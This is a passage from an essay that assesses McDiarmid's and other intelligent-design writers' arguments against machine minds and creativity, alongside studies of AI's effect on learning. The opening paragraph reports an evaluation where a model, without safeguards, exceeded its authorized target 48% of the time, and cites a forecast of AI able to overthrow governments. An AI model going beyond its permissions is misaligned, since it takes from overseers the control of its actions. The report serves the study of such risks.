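None of these steps involves consciousness. A critic can still deny that AI systems will have stable goals, or that they will be capable enough to resist control, but both are questions about behavior. OpenAI, for example, tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

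The alignment researcher Paul Christiano frames his warning in terms of capability and control. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, unless the companies slow down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Many researchers would put the chance lower. Sceptics about machine consciousness can also separate intelligence from consciousness. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* describes present systems as arguably already intelligent and asks separately whether any could be conscious.

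### Letting machines do the thinking

In 2022, McDiarmid followed the forecast with a warning of his own. In *WALL-E*, passengers on a spaceship live in armchairs while machines choose their meals, hairstyles and clothes. They have lost the ability to walk and, worse in his view, the habit of thinking, without any hostile AI conquering them. He sees the same trend in satellite navigation, recommendation algorithms and automated decisions about loans and hiring. He gave only general advice then, which was to safeguard human thinking and use AI to enhance what people can do.

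By 2026 McDiarmid's case included practical advice. In the *Tribune* article, as republished by Mind Matters, he tells readers to create something every day and, before opening a chatbot, to ask how it will infringe on their own creativity, whether they could get help elsewhere, and what they will lose mentally and spiritually by using it. In *Why We Keep Falling for Thinking Machines*, a post on his Substack newsletter The Human Adventure, he adds that people should keep AI "limited and advisory", avoid giving it names, turn off AI features they do not need, and not let it do what they can or should do themselves. McDiarmid (2026) says convenience diminishes agency, weakens creativity and distorts relationships.

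The evidence on whether AI weakens people's thinking is mixed. University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) draws on *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They divided 54 people into groups who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, which the researchers interpreted as lower engagement. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. In a later session, some of the ChatGPT users wrote unaided, and their connectivity was still weaker than that of people who had written without tools from the start. But only 18 people took part in that session, and the ChatGPT users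 had had less practice at writing unaided.

Randomized trials of AI tutors test learning more directly. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. That is enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The strongest students gained most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite at a US university. Across 30 instructors, course sections with access to an AI tutor ended with final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course, roughly equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

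The trials differ in country, age group and subject, so the contrast cannot show that the teachers made the difference. An earlier experiment, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), isolated the effect of how the AI helps. Among nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and others with a version that gave hints but not answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, those students scored 17% lower than classmates who had practised without it. The version that gave hints largely removed the harm. This supports McDiarmid's advice to keep AI advisory more than it supports his advice to use less of it.

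## How does intelligent design enter, and what do his colleagues add?

McDiarmid brings in intelligent design with his last piece of advice in the *Tribune* article, which is to "consider the source of your creativity". He takes from Berdyaev the idea that creativity is possible in the world only because someone created the world. In the text that Mind Matters republished, he adds that scientists have found "bountiful evidence of complexity and engineering in living systems", and that "evolved necessity" is unlikely to have produced it.

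He prepares for this earlier in the article. He takes the Genesis story of the naming of the animals as a hint that people are "meant to do more than just survive", and he recalls St Paul's description of people as a masterpiece, made with intention.

### A premise or an explanation?

The argument from freedom is no stronger or weaker without design. Someone who thinks that people evolved without guidance could accept every step of it, provided they believe that people have a freedom machines lack. McDiarmid adds design afterwards, mainly to explain where people got this freedom, if they have it.

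But he also seems to treat signs of engineering in nature as evidence that people are free in Berdyaev's strong sense, and they are poor evidence for that. In McDiarmid's account, AI belongs to the world of necessity because of the code and data that engineers give it. If living things also show signs of engineering, we have reason to suspect that they too do what their maker set them up to do. Nor are these signs limited to human beings. Supporters of intelligent design often cite the bacterial flagellum, a tiny rotary motor that drives a bacterium through liquid, and McDiarmid does not suppose that bacteria create.

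A designer could also have made minds that compute, just as human engineers used computation to make machines learn, plan and talk. To rule this out, McDiarmid would need to know what the designer wanted, for example that God made people in his own image and that the image includes uncaused freedom. Many Christians believe something like this, but they get it from theology, and supporters of intelligent design usually say that their theory does not identify the designer.

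Berdyaev is an awkward ally on this point because he traced human freedom to the abyss that, according to Boehme, existed before God. In Berdyaev's system, therefore, nobody designed human freedom.

### Faith and machine minds

In 1950, Turing considered the religious objection that God gives souls to people but not to machines. He replied that this would limit God's power. He suggested that people who built a thinking machine would, like parents, be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing was not a believer and may have been teasing, but some Christians have seriously reached similar conclusions.

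Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, addressed the question in "From Mechanism to Mind", a 1953 paper for the Victoria Institute, a Christian society. He held that a mechanical account of the brain and a personal account of the mind describe the same activity from two standpoints. Even a complete mechanical account would therefore not rule out the personal one. He later gave the example of an electric sign. An engineer can describe every bulb and wire without mentioning the advertisement, but the advertisement is still there. MacKay saw no religious reason to declare thinking machines impossible.

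Russell Bjork, a computer scientist at Gordon College, a Christian college in Massachusetts, came to much the same view in "Artificial Intelligence and the Soul" (2008). He argued that the soul, as the Bible describes it, need not be a separate thing that God adds to the body and might emerge from the body's workings. In his view, human worth comes from God's purpose for people, so they would keep it even if a machine could do everything they do.

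Anil Seth, the British neuroscientist who wrote the *Noema* essay on conscious AI, doubts that machines will be conscious, but his argument doesn't involve a designer. He suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. A brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body that keeps it going, and Seth thinks feelings originate in this process. A computer has no stake in its own survival. He also doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, the way engineers separate software from hardware.

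The philosopher David Chalmers has the best-known argument against this view. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals, so her behavior never changes. If her experience faded, she would go on sincerely reporting vivid colors and pains that she no longer had. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, and concludes that the right organization is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. Seth replies that neurons don't only send signals but also take in nutrients and clear waste, so perhaps only another neuron could be a perfect replacement.

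So belief in a creator does not rule out machine minds, nor is it needed to doubt them. McDiarmid has to support his conclusion with other arguments, and most of those come from his colleagues.

### Jay Richards: people know they are agents

McDiarmid interviewed Jay Richards, who then taught business at the Catholic University of America, at a technology conference in 2019. Excerpts appear in Mind Matters' *Jay Richards*. The two were discussing Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularize the singularity. Richards said that believers can start from the theological view that humans are both material and spiritual, but he thought anyone could start from common sense. He argued that people know most directly that they are agents, who sometimes act under coercion and sometimes choose freely. They also hold one another responsible, which assumes that a wrongdoer could have done otherwise.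 Richards concluded that everyone, including atheists, already knows that people are more than machines.

The experience of choosing does not reveal what produces the choice. Nobody can feel their own neurons at work, so choosing would presumably feel the same if neurons did all of it. Richards can appeal to responsibility instead, but compatibilists reply that a thief could have done otherwise in the sense that he would have if he had cared more about his victim. And even if introspection assures Richards that he is an agent, he cannot use it to show that a machine is not one.

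McDiarmid's colleague Richards also told him that because people bear the image of a creative God, "we have the capacity to create things that were not there before". About six years later, in 2026, McDiarmid defined creative freedom in nearly the same words, as "the capacity to bring forth what wasn't there before", and credited Berdyaev.

### Robert Marks and the halting problem

In *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*, an excerpt from *Non-Computable You*, Marks (2022) offers what looks more like a proof. He argues that computers can only follow algorithms, so they cannot do anything non-algorithmic. His main example is biting into a lemon. Nobody can convey the taste to a man born without taste or smell, and Marks infers that nobody could write a program to duplicate it. He counts such felt qualities, which philosophers call "qualia", as non-computable, along with understanding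 and creativity.

The word "non-computable" comes from mathematics, where the standard example is the halting problem: will a given program ever stop? Often the answer is easy. A program that starts at 10 and keeps subtracting 1 until it reaches 0 will stop. One that starts at 10 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches 0 will run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no single program can get the answer right in every case. The proof goes roughly like this:

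1. Suppose someone has written a program, Checker, that reads the code of any program and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
2. A second programmer then writes Contrary, which runs Checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite. If the output is "stops", Contrary loops forever. If it is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
3. Checker's output about Contrary is therefore wrong either way, so Checker cannot exist.

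This limit applies to every algorithm, but it does not show that people can do better. Suppose a program tests the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and which Marks still listed as unsolved in September 2026. To beat the algorithms, people would have to get every such case right, and they plainly can't. In IEEE SMC's *Robert Marks* (2026), he likens AI's limits to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge, but a person using those tools can't do it either.

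Marks goes from Turing's theorem to the mind in a single step. In Mind Matters' *Can a Computer Be a Person?*, he asks whether people do anything non-computable and replies that "those I would claim include sentience, consciousness, understanding, and creativity." He calls this a claim, and no theorem supports it. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, objects that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of thinking non-computable, and that no such argument has won the general acceptance Turing's has. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both tried to give one, using Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They argued that people can see the truth of a statement the system cannot prove. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know the system is consistent,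 and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a human mind.

The lemon example is different because Turing's result is about questions that have a right answer, and a taste is not an answer to anything. Neither is digestion. A simulated stomach digests nothing, but nobody concludes that stomachs have a power beyond algorithms. Marks could say that this is his point, that simulating a thing is not having it. He would then be making Searle's argument, extended from understanding to feeling. It is a serious argument, but the mathematics adds nothing to it. It also matters little that Marks cannot describe the taste to the man without taste. Marks needed no description himself, because he has the right kind of body. He needs to show that no computer could be the right kind of thing, and the example of the man without taste doesn't show that.

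In Mind Matters' *Get a Sneak Peek of the New Non-Computable You Audiobook* (2022), Marks accuses believers in strong AI of appealing to a "software of the gaps", unwritten code that will supposedly account for consciousness one day. This is a fair complaint against anyone who is certain that machines will be conscious, but not against Rapaport, who claims only that there is "no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed".

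The argument does not depend on a soul. Penrose thinks the mind is non-computable but looks for the reason in physics. *Siri, Am I Just a Meat Computer?*, a Salvo article by an editor of Marks's book, argues that people are beyond computation largely because God made them in his image. As with McDiarmid, the religious claim explains a difference that the writer already accepts.

### Marks's test for creativity

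In ID the Future's *Angus Menuge* (2026), an episode that McDiarmid introduced on September 2, Marks distinguished "horizontal innovation", which combines known ideas, from real creativity. His example of horizontal innovation was OpenAI's solution to problem 90, the unit distance conjecture, on a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Gowers thought no human should get the credit for this result. Marks was unimpressed because the model had applied a known area of mathematics that others had not tried on the problem. He said that solving a long-studied problem such as the Riemann hypothesis would be creative, and that he would reassess his view if AI did this "without human intervention", but he added that "it isn't going to happen".

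Less than three months later, the Riemann hypothesis was proved. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement that he had found the proof "working with Claude", so the result does not meet Marks's condition or refute him. Marks had also said in the episode that credit should probably go to a human who guides an AI to a proof. But Marks had called the problem a test of creativity, and the human guide says that Claude outpaced him near the end. Sumner's run, which had almost no human guidance, came closer to meeting Marks's condition but did not solve the problem.

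However, no proof could have tested whether creativity is non-computable. Marks himself wrote in 2022 that "all mathematical proofs are algorithmic". A program that listed every possible string of symbols in order and checked each one would eventually reach a proof of any provable theorem, but it would take far too long to be practical. Claude found a proof in a useful amount of time, which Turing's theorem does not rule out.

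### Angus Menuge: insight, loops and free will

Menuge, a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin, gives the most developed case of the group. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (2025), he names five abilities that he thinks no purely physical system will have: insight, "meta-insight", free will, knowledge of necessary truths, and creativity beyond recombination.

Insight means understanding why something is true. Menuge's example is modus ponens, the rule that if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true. A language model can learn this rule from its training text, but it would lose the rule if developers retrained it on enough bad reasoning. A student who has followed the proof would still accept the rule after months of exposure to fallacies. Menuge concludes that the model never understood the rule.

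The comparison is unfair. Retraining changes the model's weights directly, which is more like operating on the student's brain than arguing with her, and brain damage can impair people's logic too. A fairer test would be to argue with both. Chatbots do sometimes give in to a user who insists on a falsehood, which supports Menuge's argument, but some models do it much less than others. His deeper reply is that logical rules are abstract and exist outside space and time, so no physical system can interact with them. He holds that people know them because an immaterial soul perceives them, but he does not explain how a soul perceives something that has no location and no effects.

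Meta-insight is the ability to see where a set of instructions leads. A colleague of Menuge's once put two entries in the index of a book: "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". Readers see the joke and stop, whereas a program in an infinite loop runs until something outside it intervenes. Menuge concedes that people cannot always spot a loop, and he does not rest his case on the halting problem. He argues instead that people can get themselves out of a loop. Programmers can add an error-handler that detects loops, but Menuge, following Lucas, says that this makes a different machine, so the original never freed itself.

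An engineer can avoid this problem by building in the error-handler from the start, so that the machine stops itself without new code. People may work the same way, with one part of the brain monitoring the rest. Menuge rejects this suggestion because he thinks consciousness has no separable parts, but that comes close to assuming the immaterial soul he set out to prove. He told ID the Future that he would give up the argument if a machine recognized a loop and left it without added code. Chatbots can already explain why the two index entries are circular and then stop, though Menuge would no doubt deny that they recognize anything.

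His argument about free will starts from the fact that a computer's program and data fix either its next state or the chances of each possible next state. He says people can treat the same data in different ways. For example, a guest at a noisy party can tune in to one friend's voice. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder can learn to turn their attention away from an urge, and the psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz found changes in their brains after ten weeks of this therapy.

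These examples show that attention and effort matter, but not that they are anything other than brain activity. The guest's ears receive the same sound, but her brain is in a different state because she has just seen a friend she wants to hear. A computer in a different internal state will also process the same sound differently. To show that people have the power Menuge describes, someone would have to hold a person's entire state fixed and see them choose differently, and no experiment can do that. In the same conversation, Marks cited Egnor's claim that researchers have found no brain signal for vetoing an impulse. But the neuroscientists Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard reported one in 2007, in a part of the frontal cortex that was more active when people canceled a movement than when they made it.

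Menuge also relies on what Chalmers calls the "hard problem", that no physical description of a brain implies that it is conscious. This is a real difficulty for materialism. But the book Menuge cites for it, *The Conscious Mind* (1996), also defends strong AI. Chalmers thinks that materialism is false and that a machine running the right program could still be conscious, so even a successful argument against materialism would not settle whether machines can be conscious.

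### William Dembski: idols and oracles

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, is one of the main theorists of intelligent design. His *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, an essay from about 2024, contains two arguments that he does not keep separate. He calls general AI an idol, a human product that people revere at the expense of humanity and God. He also argues that general AI is "inherently unattainable".

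The charge of idolatry does not depend on whether the technology works. Dembski says an idol gets its power from people's faith in it, and someone could worship a machine that really was more capable than any human. He connects this charge to design more directly than McDiarmid does. He lists Satan's rebellion, Darwinian evolution and general AI as cases where people say a creation surpasses its creator. Readers who accept evolution, as nearly all biologists do, will take it as proof that this can happen.

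Dembski's technical argument is about what computer scientists call an oracle, a source of information outside an algorithm. He cites research on "model collapse", in which language models trained repeatedly on their own output become steadily worse. He infers that AI needs people as its oracles and could never leave them behind. Menuge cites the same research, including a model that started from text about English architecture and was producing nonsense about jackrabbits by the ninth generation. Those experiments trained models on unfiltered output. A system that tests its output against something reliable, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker, gets new information without a person supplying it. Dembski knows that AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but he objects that the real world is not so neat, which is a fair objection for many tasks.

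He also argues that a neural network cannot output anything fundamentally new because it works in a space with a finite number of dimensions. But a phone displays every photograph using the same few million pixels, and people still take new photographs.

Dembski sees that his argument could apply to people, who would then also need an oracle to be creative. He replies that physics does not exclude information from "transcendent sources", and compares people to radios that play music broadcast from elsewhere. To support this, he cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that a solution came to him as he stepped onto a bus. But Poincaré had been working hard on related questions, so unconscious thought is at least as good an explanation. Without the transcendent source, Dembski has no reason to treat brains and computers differently.

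He predicts that general AI will never arrive but that people will use AI to make it seem as if it has. Anyone who accepts this can dismiss whatever a machine does as only the appearance of general AI.

### How the six compare

| Writer | What machines lack | Kind of argument | Does it need design or an immaterial mind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McDiarmid | Freedom, and therefore creativity | A definition of creating, taken from Berdyaev | It needs uncaused human freedom; design is an added explanation |
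| Richards | Free agency | Introspection and everyday moral judgment | It needs people to be more than matter, but not design |
| Marks | Feeling, understanding, creativity | Examples, with an analogy to Turing's theorem | Neither; non-computable physics would do |
| Menuge | Insight, meta-insight, free will and two further powers | Philosophical, with some evidence from psychology | It needs an immaterial soul to answer the main objections, but not design |
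| Dembski | A source of new information; consciousness | Theological on idolatry, mathematical and empirical on feasibility | It needs a transcendent source to set people apart |
| Larson | Abduction, and so common sense | Analysis of AI's methods of inference | Neither |

McDiarmid is the only one of the six who builds on Berdyaev, but he was not the first to use Berdyaev in this debate. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2024) had already used both Larson and Berdyaev against the idea that computers could understand, arguing that people "dehumanize the person in order to humanize the machine".

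McDiarmid also differs from his colleagues in his choice of examples. Menuge uses Leonardo, Einstein and Gödel, and Marks likes to cite Nikola Tesla and Paul McCartney. Most people never do anything comparable, so an argument from genius groups most of humanity with the machines. McDiarmid avoids this problem by using home-cooked meals and letters, but these examples make it harder for him to explain why a machine's modest products should not count.

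McDiarmid also pays more attention than most of the others to what using AI does to people. Marks describes AI as a tool, like electricity or a bulldozer. According to his newsletter, McDiarmid told *Wall Street Journal* readers in June 2026 that it is "not just another tool". Dembski comes closest to him here, since he too wants people to put human company ahead of machines. Dembski's best example is encouraging. The world had about 80 chess grandmasters in 1972 and now has close to 2,000, partly because players train with programs that none of them can beat.

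McDiarmid relies on others for the rest of his case. He draws on Larson for his forecast, and on Richards and Menuge for any argument that the mind is more than the brain.
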